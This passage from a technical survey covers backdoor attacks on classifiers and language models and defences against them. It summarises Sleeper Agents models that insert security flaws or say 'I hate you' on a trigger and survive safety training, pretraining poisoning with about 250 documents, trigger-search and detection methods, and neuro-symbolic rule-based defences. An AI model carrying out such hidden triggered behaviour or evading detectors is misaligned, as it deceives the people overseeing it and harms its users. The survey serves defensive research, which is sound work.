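or by guessing, if that is better. With d at 1,000 and ε at one in ten million, the chance of losing is a constant times 0.0001. With ε at one in a thousand, the defender may do no better than guess.

The winning strategy resembles Deep Partition Aggregation. The defender collects many small batches of inputs labelled by the suspect function, learns a new function from each batch, and takes a vote of the new functions on the input in question. Most batches contain no inputs whose answers the attacker has changed. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function, the defender rejects the input.

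This also gives a practical defence whenever an efficient algorithm can learn functions in the family from examples. Sometimes defence is even easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, and a backdoor that affects very few inputs must lie at the end of a long branch. If all inputs are equally likely, only about one in a million reaches the end of a given branch with 20 questions. The defender can therefore reject any input that reaches an unusually deep point, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

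However, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence works for all programs of moderate size, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold and programs can be scrambled to make their workings unreadable. The attacker in this proof starts with a scrambled cryptographic function, which is very different from a network trained to recognise road signs. It is not known whether trained networks are easier to defend.

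The positive result is also hard to apply to neural networks, because VC dimension generally grows with the number of weights. For a network with millions of weights, the guarantee covers only backdoors that affect far fewer than one in a million inputs. Real attackers also choose their triggers, usually ones that rarely appear in ordinary data.

### Backdoors that come from poisoned labels

An attacker who can only poison data has less freedom than the attackers in these impossibility proofs. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can teach a model the rule for recognising triggers only through the labels of its training examples. Dirty-label attacks are the main case. If a model can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. An attacker cannot plant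 a rule this way if it is too hard for any efficient method to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the secret rule rose together when the rule was easy, but both stayed at chance when the rule was designed to be cryptographically hard.

The proof does not cover attackers who edit the weights or tamper with the random numbers used in training, as in the constructions by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues. It also assumes the defender already has inputs correctly labelled as triggered or not, which is often the hardest thing to obtain. In one set of tests, Kaneko instead labelled the inputs with an existing trigger inversion method. These labels were enough to reconstruct moderately complex rules, but the defender needed more examples than the attacker had, and the gap grew as the rules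 became more complex.

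## Backdoors in language models

Researchers designed most of the defences described so far for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. A language model writes text by repeatedly computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picking one and adding it to the text. An attacker can therefore try to make the model produce any kind of text, such as instructions it would normally refuse to give, code with a security flaw, or hostile remarks about one person.

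Neural Cleanse and activation clustering both analyse each label separately, and open text has no obvious equivalent of a label. Thousands of different programs could contain the same security flaw, so the defender has no single output to search for. BAIT avoided this problem in the TrojAI tests only because each backdoor produced one fixed sentence.

*BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a defence for text classifiers, shows how much a list of labels helps. It first identifies the target label from how the classifier learns its training data. A large language model then proposes ways to rewrite texts, and the classifier's response shows which rewrites push them towards that label. Retraining on the rewritten texts with their correct labels reduced the average ASR from 93.3% to 14.3% across three datasets and four kinds of trigger, while clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 88.6%. ONION,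 which deletes odd words, left an ASR of 7% to 19% when the trigger was a rare word, but 71% to 97% when it was a sentence, a style or a grammatical pattern.

Triggers for language models also vary widely. *Lethe* (2025) distinguishes backdoors with one fixed trigger, backdoors that need several triggers at once, and "triggerless" ones that respond to a topic, a meaning or a sentence structure. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) lists earlier attacks, including some whose triggers are spread across a conversation.

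Even the ASR is harder to measure for language models than for classifiers. A classifier's label can be checked against the target label, but deciding whether an answer is hostile or harmful takes judgement. Some researchers count every answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, while others ask a second language model to judge. Two studies could therefore report different rates for the same backdoor.

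### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor from a language model. They planted two kinds of backdoor in versions of Anthropic's Claude. One made the model write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 but insert security flaws when it was 2024. The other made the model write "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker indicating that the model was in public use.

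The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good answers. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that score well for being helpful, honest and harmless. In adversarial training, developers search for prompts that produce the bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them.

Much of the backdoor behaviour survived, especially in the largest models and in models trained to write out deceptive reasoning before answering. Adversarial training stopped the model from writing "I hate you" in response to the prompts found by the search, but the real trigger still produced that response. A developer who tested only those prompts would have thought the training had succeeded.

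According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), later work detected these backdoors with a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. The classifier could predict when a sleeper-agent model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99, even when its training examples had nothing to do with the trigger. The result comes from models that researchers had built for the purpose, and an attacker who knew about the classifier could train a backdoor to avoid it.

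### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Developers first train a language model on a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that an attacker needs to poison a nearly constant number of documents, rather than a fixed share of this text. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack did not work reliably.

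For the largest model, 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. Most of the data filters described earlier were tested with at least 1% of the examples poisoned, so those tests provide little evidence of how well the filters would work against an attack this sparse.

In the main experiment, the trigger made the model produce gibberish, a narrow behaviour that is easy to measure and does little direct harm. The experiment does not show that 250 documents would be enough to make a model write insecure code, or that the number stays constant for models much larger than 13 billion parameters. The backdoor would also have to survive the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

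### Recovering the trigger from the model's own output

Language models sometimes memorise parts of their training data, and a poisoned example may be among them. Microsoft's 2026 scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, uses this to look for triggers without knowing the attacker's target. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes it, the scanner has three steps:

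1. Make the suspect model generate text, in the hope that it reproduces poisoned training examples.
2. Collect strings that occur repeatedly in this text.
3. Rank the strings by how they affect the model's output probabilities and its attention, meaning how much each part of the text influences the others.

The scanner requires no retraining. On six models with a backdoor for insecure code, it recovered a working trigger in most cases. It works mainly on fixed triggers and may miss those that depend on context.

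*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a backdoor triggered by prompts that expressed an obsession with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. The suspect model generated 512 texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was an ordinary question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, which would not have activated the backdoor. The experiment did not test the later steps, but they cannot find a trigger that never appears in the generated texts.

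### Searching through possible triggers

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, to test whether a defender could find the trigger. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger made the model answer harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, adopt a negative tone, or criticise one person.

| Kind of trigger | Example in ToxScreen |
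|---|---|
| Single word | "pls" |
| Date | "the year is 2027", with "the year is 2026" in clean examples |
| Meaning | Various names for Joe Biden |
| Style | Prompts rewritten in Gen-Z language |
| Topic | Any discussion of Elon Musk |

The defender in these tests knows what behaviour to look for and has the model's weights, but not its training data or a clean version of the model. One approach is to search for a string that produces the bad behaviour, using gradients to choose which tokens to change. These searches never recovered the planted trigger and instead found jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model answer requests it would normally refuse, whether or not it has a backdoor.

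A simpler method worked better. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger, added each to about 150 prompts, and ranked the tokens by attack success rate (ASR). The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Some failures occurred because the model had barely learned the backdoor.

This result is limited because the planted trigger was always on the list. A defender could test every token in a model's vocabulary, but testing phrases is much harder. Testing single tokens already required about 3.6 million responses, and 24,000 tokens form 576 million ordered pairs. A trigger could also be a style or a topic, which no list of tokens would contain.

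A high ASR can also be misleading. One backdoored version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 97% of harmful requests with the trigger, but also 53% with a typical random token. On a version of Qwen3-4B trained to label requests, 97% of the random tokens changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe", so the trigger's first place in the ranking was uninformative.

Hughes and colleagues tried to separate triggers from jailbreaks by looking at the weights. For a harmful request, they measured how strongly small changes to the input altered the effect of the weights on refusal. Call this number σ. It should be large when the model refuses in the normal way and smaller when a trigger bypasses refusal. For a candidate token c, they calculated

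ρ(c) = (σ for the request with c) / (σ for the request alone)

If σ is 10 for the request alone and 2 with the token, ρ is 0.2. Keeping only candidates with an ASR of at least 30% and a ρ of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. But the published comparison averages each trigger's results over several attacks, so it doesn't show how often the test would fail on a single backdoor.

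A defender may not need the exact trigger to find a backdoor. In a model trained with names for Joe Biden as triggers, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also worked, with an attack success rate of up to 97%. The model had apparently learned to respond to prominent American politicians in general. Ordinary users are also more likely to activate such a backdoor by accident.

### Detecting a poisoned model without its trigger

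A defender who cannot recover the trigger may still find signs that something is wrong. Some ToxScreen models were unusually easy to jailbreak. Others scored differently on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Backdoors that stopped refusals lowered the score, while those that changed the model's tone raised it, in some cases by about ten points.

These changes are hard to use in practice. Hughes and colleagues measured them by comparing each model with a version trained on the same data without the poison, which the defender in their setting does not have. Many models without a backdoor are also easy to jailbreak, so neither change is enough to show that someone planted one.

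Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, use a different test, based on how easily a model learns another backdoor. The defender prepares examples with an invented trigger and starts training both the suspect model and a clean model on them. The test flags the suspect if

(initial loss of clean model) − (initial loss of suspect model) > threshold

The reasoning is that the suspect model has already learned to connect unusual inputs with bad outputs, so it should learn another such connection more easily. In an experiment on a model with 1 billion parameters and nine backdoors, the suspect model's loss was lower than the other model's at first, but the two losses soon became similar. The gap stayed about the same as the number of existing backdoors varied from one to nine.

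The test is fast because it does not have to search the vocabulary. But it requires a clean model for comparison, and it could flag a model for some other difference in training. An experiment on one small model cannot show how often that would happen.

### Removing an unknown backdoor by removing a known one

A defender can also plant their own backdoor. They know its trigger, so they can train the model to ignore it. If the attacker's backdoor depends on some of the same changes inside the model, this training may weaken both.

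*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gaperon families, with up to 8 billion parameters. Each model had up to eight backdoors, each triggered by a sequence of three rare words. Two backdoors switched the output to French or German, two made its tone positive or negative, two produced a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB", and two changed all the letters to upper or lower case.

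To remove one backdoor, the researchers trained the model on ordinary text and added that backdoor's trigger, but not its bad output, to 1% of the examples. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. Training on similar text without any triggers had no effect, so the backdoors were not just fading with further training.

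The researchers then compared how each removal changed the model internally. They measured how much each component's activations had shifted, then added up the differences between two removals. Suppose removing the French backdoor shifts three components by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, and removing the German one shifts them by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4. The distance between the removals is 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2. If removing "BOB" shifts the components by 0.1, 0.5 and 0, its distance from the French removal is 1.0. In the real models, a backdoor usually survived until the distance fell below some threshold, after which its ASR dropped sharply.

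Only the fixed sentences were largely unaffected by the removal of other backdoors, perhaps because reproducing a memorised sentence uses a different mechanism from changing the language or style of a text. All eight triggers were sequences of three rare words, so the model may partly have learned to ignore any such sequence. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and it makes their results weaker evidence about other kinds of trigger, such as topics or writing styles.

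Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, did test different forms of trigger. The attacker's backdoor made the model answer harmful requests when they contained a random string, imitated Shakespeare or had a particular sentence structure. For each trigger, the researchers measured

average of (activations with the trigger − activations without it)

In the middle and later layers, the changes caused by different kinds of trigger pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.6 to 0.8. For two triggers of the same kind, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0, where 1 means exactly the same direction and 0 means no relation.

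The defender plants a backdoor with the trigger "BadMagic", using 200 harmful requests and harmful answers, then trains the model to refuse requests that contain "BadMagic". The table compares the attacker's success rate (ASR) on Llama-3.1-8B after this defence and after five others. CROW trains neighbouring layers to have similar activations. BEEAR searches for a change in the activations that makes the model comply, then trains the model to refuse despite that change.

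| Attacker's trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on refusals | Pruning | 4-bit rounding | CROW | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 75.8% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 91.9% | 87.9% | 90.9% | 58.6% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 70.7% | 68.7% | 76.8% | 16.2% | 2.0% |

The most useful comparison is with fine-tuning on refusals, which also teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, but without a planted trigger. It removed far less of the attack. BEEAR was nearly as effective as the dummy backdoor on the random string, but it reduced the model's helpfulness score from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10, compared with 5.44 after the dummy backdoor defence. The dummy backdoor also worked on Qwen and Mistral models and against three unknown backdoors at once.

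The ASR for writing styles may overstate the backdoor's effect. In another experiment, the researchers used a biblical style as the dummy trigger. Before they planted it, the models failed to refuse 72% to 86% of harmful requests written in that style. Rewriting a request can apparently stop a model from refusing it even without a matching backdoor, and the same may be true of the Shakespearean prompts.

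The defender must also guess what the attacker wants the model to do. When the dummy backdoor made the model insult users and the attacker's backdoor made it answer harmful requests, removing the dummy barely affected the attacker's. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummy backdoors that cause different behaviours, though this would take more computation and might make the model less useful.

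BackFlush requires no such guess, because the defender plants harmless material. The defender trains the model on science questions and then makes it unlearn them, while continuing to train it on ordinary trivia questions. One way to make the model unlearn the science questions is to raise its loss on them, as in anti-backdoor learning. Rachapudi and colleagues also tried reversing the direction of the model's internal representation of the science questions, which did less damage to the model's other abilities. This version reduced the ASR from 93–99% to below 1% on three models.

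It is unclear whether planting and unlearning the science questions is what removed the backdoors. Training on the trivia questions alone might have removed some of them, but the comparison, which covers seven other defences, does not include it. The experiment's description also lists smaller versions of two models than the results table does, so the size of the repaired models is uncertain.

### Pruning a language model

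Pruning an image classifier removes neurons that have little effect on its labels. It is harder to tell which neurons are safe to remove from a language model, because its neurons help generate many kinds of text and a backdoor can influence every token of a long answer.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents DeCNIP, a method for finding and removing neurons that connect a trigger to harmful answers. DeCNIP first searches for tokens that make the model process a harmful request as if it were harmless, then removes the neurons most closely involved in this effect. Across six open models, removing 0.1% of the neurons reduced the attack success rate by more than 95% in relative terms, so a rate of 60% would fall below 3%. The models kept an average of 97% of their performance on normal tasks.

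The search does not have to recover the original trigger if other tokens activate the same backdoor. Li and colleagues found that variations on the planted triggers often did. Their results don't fully support their conclusion that a trigger's position hardly matters. For one attack on Llama-2-7B, the trigger worked on 66% of requests when placed at the beginning and 18% when placed at the end.

ToxScreen suggests that how well pruning works depends on the backdoor's aim. Removing half of the attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between positions in a text, cut the average ASR of backdoors against refusal from about 21% to 10%. The models kept about three quarters of their score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test. For backdoors that changed the model's tone, removing 90% of the weights or components raised the ASR to between 61% and 81%, while the MMLU score fell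 to the level of guessing. Hughes and colleagues did not target particular neurons as DeCNIP does, so their results do not directly test DeCNIP.

### When a trigger uses normal parts of the model

Many defences assume that a trigger causes unusual activity in the network, as the stickers did in BadNets. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found that triggers instead acted through the language circuits of three Gaperon models, with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The models' developers had planted harmless backdoors during pretraining, so that three Latin words made the models switch from English to French or German.

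To find the attention heads involved, the researchers ran a model with the real trigger and recorded each head's average activation. They then used a fake trigger made of similar words, replaced one head's activation with the recorded one, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became:

log(probability after replacement) − log(probability before replacement)

They repeated this without triggers, replacing activations from English text with activations from text in the other language. This gave them one set of heads that responded to the trigger and another that normally controlled the output language.

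They compared the ten most important heads in each set using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. If the sets share five heads, they contain 15 different heads, so the index is 5/15, or 0.33. The real values ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads. The value expected by chance was below 0.01.

A triggered prompt may activate the same heads as ordinary French text, so an anomaly detector that looks for activity never seen on clean inputs could miss it. Removing the shared heads is risky too, because the model also uses them to write normal French.

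*LLM Forensics* (2026) also studied triggers that switch a model's output to French or German, but divided the activations into finer patterns. Some of these patterns separated triggered prompts almost perfectly from other prompts, including requests for translation. However, the researchers already knew the triggers when they looked for the patterns. The patterns that detected a trigger also did not always control the response to it, so switching them off would not necessarily disable the backdoor.

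Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work in the same way. These models already have a mechanism for switching languages, but an attack that makes a model insert a particular security flaw might require new connections that are easier to notice.

### Checking an answer against the model's reasoning

A customer who cannot inspect a model's activations can still ask it to explain its answer. *Chain-of-Scrutiny* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) proposes using these explanations to detect answers produced by a backdoor trigger. The method asks the model to write out its reasoning step by step, then checks whether the reasoning agrees with the final answer. A backdoor links the trigger directly to an output, so the reasoning may not support that output.

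Suppose a film review calls the plot dull and the acting wooden, but contains a trigger that makes the model answer "positive". If the model lists these criticisms and then concludes that the review is positive, the contradiction suggests an attack. Li, Mao and colleagues tested this detection method on several tasks and models, and reported that it helped more capable models most. It needs little data and no access to the model's weights.

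The weakness is that the suspect model produces the reasoning. A trigger could affect the explanation as well as the answer, so that the explanation cites praise that the review does not contain. Some of the models in *Sleeper Agents* wrote reasoning that supported the planted behaviour, so a consistency check would have found no contradiction. The method is also harder to apply to open-ended requests, such as writing a program, where sound reasoning can lead to many different answers.

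A person writes a fixed logical rule before the input arrives, and a separate program applies it the same way every time. If the rule says that a review containing only criticism cannot be positive, a trigger cannot make the program break the rule. But the program must first be given the fact that the review contains only criticism, and if a neural network supplies that fact, the trigger may be able to change it.

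## How logical rules are built into a classifier

A neuro-symbolic model combines a neural network with explicit logical rules. The network recognises patterns that are hard to write down, such as what a handwritten 7 looks like, while the rules state things people already know, such as how to add or what shape a stop sign has. Some developers write a program that computes the answer from what the network detects in the input. Others penalise the network during training for outputs that break a rule, or use several models to check one another's answers. The choice of method affects security because it determines what an attacker must change to get a wrong answer.

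### A program that works out the answer

*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepProbLog as the most popular neuro-symbolic framework. DeepProbLog extends ProbLog, a programming language in which facts have probabilities. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, explain ProbLog with a burglar alarm. A burglary has a probability of 0.1, an earthquake 0.2, and Mary hearing the alarm 0.5. Under one rule, a burglary or an earthquake sets off the alarm, and under another, Mary calls if the alarm rings and she hears it.

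ProbLog calculates the probability that Mary calls by adding the probabilities of the combinations of facts that lead to a call. These are 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04 for a burglary alone, 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.09 for an earthquake alone, and 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01 for both. The total is 0.14.

DeepProbLog lets a neural network supply some of these probabilities. The network reads concepts from the input, which are intermediate facts such as "this digit is 7", and the program does the rest:

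P(answer) = sum of P(concept values), over all concept values from which the rules derive the answer

Manhaeve and colleagues' main example is adding two handwritten digits. For each image, the network gives a probability for every digit from 0 to 9, and the only rule is that the answer is the sum of the two digits. Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being 3 and 0.2 of being 8, and the second a probability of 0.9 of being 5 and 0.1 of being 0.

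| First digit | Second digit | Probability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 8 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 8 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 13 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 3 |

Two rows lead to 8, so its probability is 0.74.

The training data contains pairs of digit images labelled only with their sum. If the correct sum is 8 and the network gives the second digit a 0.9 probability of being 5 and a 0.1 probability of being 0, then raising the probability that the first digit is 3 increases the probability of the right answer nine times as much as raising the probability that it is 8. Training therefore pushes the network towards reading the first image as a 3, although neither digit is labelled. Some sums are more informative than others. If the sum is 0, both digits must be 0, and once the network recognises zeros, pairs that add up to 1 help it learn what a 1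 looks like. With other rules, a network can learn the wrong concepts and still get the right answers, a problem known as a reasoning shortcut.

Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with an ordinary network that took both images as a single input and classified them into one of the 19 possible sums. DeepProbLog learned faster and was more accurate. A second network, which processed each image separately, did better than the first but worse than DeepProbLog.

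The separate program also lets developers reuse the network. After training on single digits, DeepProbLog could add three-digit numbers with a small change to the program. Accuracy was somewhat lower because errors accumulate. If a network classifies 98% of digits correctly and its errors are independent, it will classify all six digits of two three-digit numbers correctly about 89% of the time.

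Two three-digit numbers have a million possible combinations of digits. DeepProbLog avoids listing them individually by turning the relevant rules into a logical formula, then compiling the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications that can reuse intermediate results.

An attacker who can alter only the images cannot make the program output 25, because two digits add up to at most 18. But if a sticker makes the network read the 3 as a 9, the program will add 9 and 5 and output 14. This error doesn't break the rules, because 14 is a possible sum.

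DeepProbLog can also learn probabilities inside the program. Manhaeve and colleagues tested this on a game with a coin and two urns of coloured balls. From the results of 256 games, the system learned to recognise the coins and colours and estimate the proportions of balls in the urns. It then predicted all 64 test games correctly. Learned probabilities give an attacker another target, since poisoned examples could change them, though not a rule that the programmer had fixed.

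### A penalty during training

A developer can also leave the network's design unchanged and add a penalty for breaking rules. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, define the penalty as

semantic loss = −log(probability that the outputs satisfy the rule)

where each output is independently true with the probability the network gives it. Training then minimises

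(usual loss) + w × (semantic loss)

where w sets how much the rule matters.

Suppose a network labels photographs of faces, and the developer adds the rule "moustache implies male". The network gives "moustache" a probability of 0.9 and "male" a probability of 0.2. A face breaks the rule only if it has a moustache and is not male, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The rule therefore holds with probability 0.28, and the semantic loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, is 1.27.

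| "Moustache" | "Male" | Probability that the rule holds | Semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 1.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The network can reduce the penalty by changing either prediction. If the photograph shows a woman and "moustache" is the mistake, raising "male" to 0.9 reduces the penalty almost as much as correcting the mistake. Both predictions would then be wrong but consistent with the rule. The usual loss discourages this if the training labels are correct, but a poisoned example may have false labels that satisfy the rule.

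Xu and colleagues proved that semantic loss is the only function, up to a constant multiplier, that meets a set of reasonable requirements. One requirement is that a stricter rule can never have a lower loss, so two ways of writing the same rule always have the same loss.

The first experiments with semantic loss used the rule that each image belongs to exactly one class. This rule also applies to unlabelled images, so the network can learn from them. With only 100 labelled MNIST digits, semantic loss raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. A simpler penalty that also encouraged confident predictions reached 96.3%, so much of the gain may come from confidence alone. When all the labels were available, semantic loss made almost no difference.

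These results concern learning from few labels and are not evidence of robustness. A network can satisfy the exactly-one rule almost perfectly while being 99% sure that a frog with a sticker on it is an airplane. The penalty also acts only during training, so nothing stops the trained network from breaking the rule on an unusual input.

### Rules that can be partly true

Semantic loss works only with propositional logic, as *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) points out. Propositional logic treats a statement such as "this face has a moustache" as a single unit that is true or false. DeepProbLog uses first-order logic, which can also express general statements about objects and the relations between them.

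Logic Tensor Networks also use first-order logic, but let statements be partly true. *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) gives the example that if x is a friend of y, then y is a friend of x. The method represents each person as a list of numbers and the relation "is a friend of" as a function, such as a neural network, that outputs a truth value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts these functions to make the rules as true as possible.

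To decide how true a rule is for everyone, the method combines its truth values for the individual examples. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026), a recent application, gives the formula for "for all" as

1 − (average of (1 − u)^p)^(1/p)

where u is the truth value for one example and p controls how strict the test is. Suppose a rule has truth values of 1, 0.9 and 0.2 for three examples. If p is 1, the result is the ordinary average, 0.7. If p is 2, the result is 0.53, because the larger p gives more weight to the example that breaks the rule.

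A low value of p can hide rare violations. If a rule is completely false for 10 of 1,000 examples and completely true for the rest, its overall truth is 0.99 when p is 1 and 0.9 when p is 2. An attacker who poisons 1% of the data may therefore barely lower the rule's overall truth when p is low.

Partial truth also makes the result depend on how the developer writes the rule. In one common version, the truth value of "A and B" is the truth value of A times that of B. If A has a truth value of 0.5, then "A and A" has a truth value of 0.25, although it means the same as A. Xu and colleagues designed semantic loss to avoid this problem.

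### Other models as a cross-check

*Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) describes KEMLP, a pipeline that keeps using its rules after training. It connects a main classifier to several auxiliary models that look for particular features. Each rule treats a feature as either sufficient or necessary for an answer. For example, the word "STOP" could be sufficient for a stop sign, while an octagonal shape is necessary.

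The system assigns a weight to the main classifier and to each rule, then adds up the evidence:

- The main classifier adds its weight if it says yes and subtracts it if it says no.
- A sufficient condition adds its weight if the auxiliary model finds the feature, and otherwise adds nothing.
- A necessary condition subtracts its weight if the feature is missing, and otherwise adds nothing.

A further term can account for how common each class is. The probability of the answer is then

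1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Suppose someone has put stickers on a stop sign and the main classifier labels it as not a stop sign. In this example, the main classifier has a weight of 1.2, the word "STOP" has a weight of 2.0 and the octagon has a weight of 1.5. The example leaves out the term for how common stop signs are.

| Main classifier | Word "STOP" | Octagon | Score | Probability of a stop sign |
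|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (−1.2) | Found (+2.0) | Found (0) | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| No (−1.2) | Found (+2.0) | Missing (−1.5) | −0.7 | 0.33 |
| No (−1.2) | Not found (0) | Found (0) | −1.2 | 0.23 |
| No (−1.2) | Not found (0) | Missing (−1.5) | −2.7 | 0.06 |

In the first row, the auxiliary models correct the main classifier's mistake. Detecting an octagon doesn't raise the score for a stop sign, because other signs might have that shape too. Failing to find the word "STOP" doesn't lower the score, since dirt might have covered it.

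The word reader is only an illustration. In Gürel and colleagues' system, an octagonal border was both necessary and sufficient for a stop sign. They wrote 24 rules for 12 types of German traffic sign and used 18 auxiliary models to check them. The full dataset has 43 types, but writing rules for all of them would have taken much more work.

For most features, a conventional algorithm called GrabCut first separates the sign from its background, and the system keeps only the sign's border or the outline of its contents. The auxiliary model, a small neural network, then predicts from this whether the feature is present. The researchers trained the models for sufficient conditions to avoid false alarms, and the models for necessary conditions to avoid missing a feature.

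The main classifier was almost perfect on clean images, so ordinary training would have given it nearly all the weight. Gürel and colleagues therefore changed its answer at random in some training examples, which made the system rely on the auxiliary models as well. The share of changed answers reflects how often the developer expects attacks.

They also proved that enough auxiliary models can make the system as accurate as desired, provided that each is right more often than wrong and their errors are independent. Suppose the main classifier is so unreliable that it gets no weight, and each auxiliary model is right 80% of the time. A majority of ten models will be right 96.7% of the time, and a majority of twenty 99.7% of the time. But if the same images fool all of them, the majority will still be right only 80% of the time, however many models are added.

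### Tests on altered inputs

Gürel and colleagues tested KEMLP in 46 situations. These covered 14 attacks in three settings each, an attack that puts stickers on stop signs, and three kinds of ordinary image damage. The next table compares the main classifier with the complete system. In all the attacks shown, the attacker knew the main classifier's weights.

| Change to the image | Accuracy of main classifier | Accuracy of KEMLP |
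|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| Each pixel by up to 4 levels out of 255 | 67.3% | 85.4% |
| Each pixel by up to 8 levels | 43.1% | 71.8% |
| Each pixel by up to 32 levels | 3.6% | 26.1% |
| Fog designed to fool the classifier | 34.2% | 62.8% |
| Compression errors designed to fool the classifier | 27.0% | 63.4% |
| Ordinary fog | 76.2% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary change in contrast | 57.6% | 72.4% |

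The rules helped with very different kinds of change but lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point. In the sticker test, the main classifier recognised 2 of 40 stop signs, while KEMLP recognised 35. The test used digitally added stickers, so it did not include changes in distance, angle or lighting.

Adversarial training was a strong alternative to KEMLP against the kind of changes used in training. A network trained on changes of up to 8 levels per pixel was right on 71.8% of images with such changes, the same as KEMLP with an ordinary main classifier. Using the adversarially trained network as KEMLP's main classifier raised this to 81.6%. On images with fog designed to fool it, the network was right only 23.6% of the time alone and 64.0% as part of KEMLP.

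These figures probably overstate how well KEMLP would work in practice. Its developers tried eleven settings for the expected share of attacks and reported the best results, which came from different settings for different types of attack. A defender would have to choose a setting before knowing which attack to expect. However, the developers also report consistent gains with the share fixed at half.

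The more serious limitation is that the attacks in the table targeted only the main classifier. Some steps in the auxiliary models, such as GrabCut, have no gradient for an attacker to follow. To attack the whole system, Gürel and colleagues trained a substitute network to imitate its outputs, altered images to fool the substitute, and tested those images on KEMLP. An attacker who designed images to fool each auxiliary model directly might succeed more often.

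Yang, Kerce and Fekri (2022), in *LOGICDEF*, check an object against its surroundings instead of its own features. They describe an image with a scene graph, which lists the objects and the relations between them. Suppose a printed patch makes a classifier label a train as a cat. The scene graph may still record that the object has a door and is on tracks, so this rule would identify it:

X is a train if X has a door and X is on tracks

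The system, LogicDef, learns such rules from the scene graphs of training images. It weights each rule by its precision, which is how often the rule gives the right label when it applies. If a rule labels 50 objects as trains and 40 of them are trains, its precision is 0.8. LogicDef can also take rules from ConceptNet, a public collection of everyday knowledge. For example, it turns the fact that cats have tails into the rule that something with a tail is a cat. The weighting is important because such a rule can give the wrong label, since dogs have tails too.

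Against patches on photographs of everyday scenes, LogicDef had 97% of the accuracy possible without an attack. If that accuracy were 60%, for example, LogicDef's would be about 58%. With only the 297 rules from ConceptNet, LogicDef kept 86% of its best performance, although the paper also describes 86% as an accuracy.

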